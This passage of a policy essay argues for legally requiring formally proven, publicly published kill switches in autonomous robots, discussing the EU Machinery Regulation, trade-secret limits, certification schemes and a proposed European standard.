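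Requirements to publish code conflict with the protection of trade secrets. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer's technical file must include the source code or programming logic of the safety software. A national authority can see this material only if it needs it to check compliance and makes a reasoned request. The authority must then keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest. The regulation therefore allows a government inspector to read a kill switch's program under these conditions, but gives no such right to a hospital that owns the robot.

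People who could enforce such requirements are also scarce. CECIMO's members say they lack the experts to meet the cybersecurity provisions, and specialists in formal verification are even rarer. An authority that can't judge a proof may check only that the manufacturer has submitted one.

Some certification schemes use formal proof. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a formally verified design. Few products reach that level, partly because of the cost, but a kill switch is far simpler than most products that go through the scheme.

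### Should the law require them?

Buyers probably won't demand proven and public switches, because the people at risk are often not the buyers. A warehouse operator chooses a robot for its price and speed, and a delivery driver who walks past it has no say. A legal requirement would protect the driver too, and no manufacturer would lose sales by paying for a better switch, since its competitors would have to do the same.

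Perlo, Robey and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI* (2025) that existing rules for industrial robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning. They recommend mandatory testing and certification. A kill switch's certificate should include a proof.

If the requirement applied only to the switch, the proof would be short and inexpensive, and the manufacturer could keep its walking software and AI secret. The Machinery Regulation already requires a machine to identify its safety software at any time. If the switch's code were public, an owner could use this to check whether outsiders had reviewed the installed version, although a hijacked robot might report the wrong one.

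If a manufacturer only had to prove that its switch met a specification it chose itself, it could choose an easy one, and the proof could be worthless. The regulator or a standards committee would have to write the specification, but any fault they overlooked, such as the jammed reset button, would then be in every switch on the market.

Laws are also slow to change. If a law had named a cryptographic method in 2025, it might already need revision because of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026. It is safer for the law to require a proven and public design and leave the choice of algorithms to a standard that experts can update.

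Small manufacturers would find a kill switch requirement hardest to meet, because they would have to hire specialists for a part that earns them nothing. Perlo and colleagues also warn that new rules that ignore existing ones could make robots less safe. They call the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation confusing, and the EU has since changed both laws to reduce it.

A good compromise would be a European standard that included a complete public design, with its specification and proof. Any manufacturer could copy the design, which would be presumed to comply. A company could still use a secret design if it convinced an independent assessor that the design was equally safe. Most small manufacturers would probably choose the public design because it would be cheaper. The draft standard for drones already includes an annex of example designs for independent flight termination.

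Writing such a standard would take years, but large buyers don't have to wait. A hospital group that orders 500 robots can make an isolated switch with published code a condition of the contract, and can ask for the proof with the first delivery.
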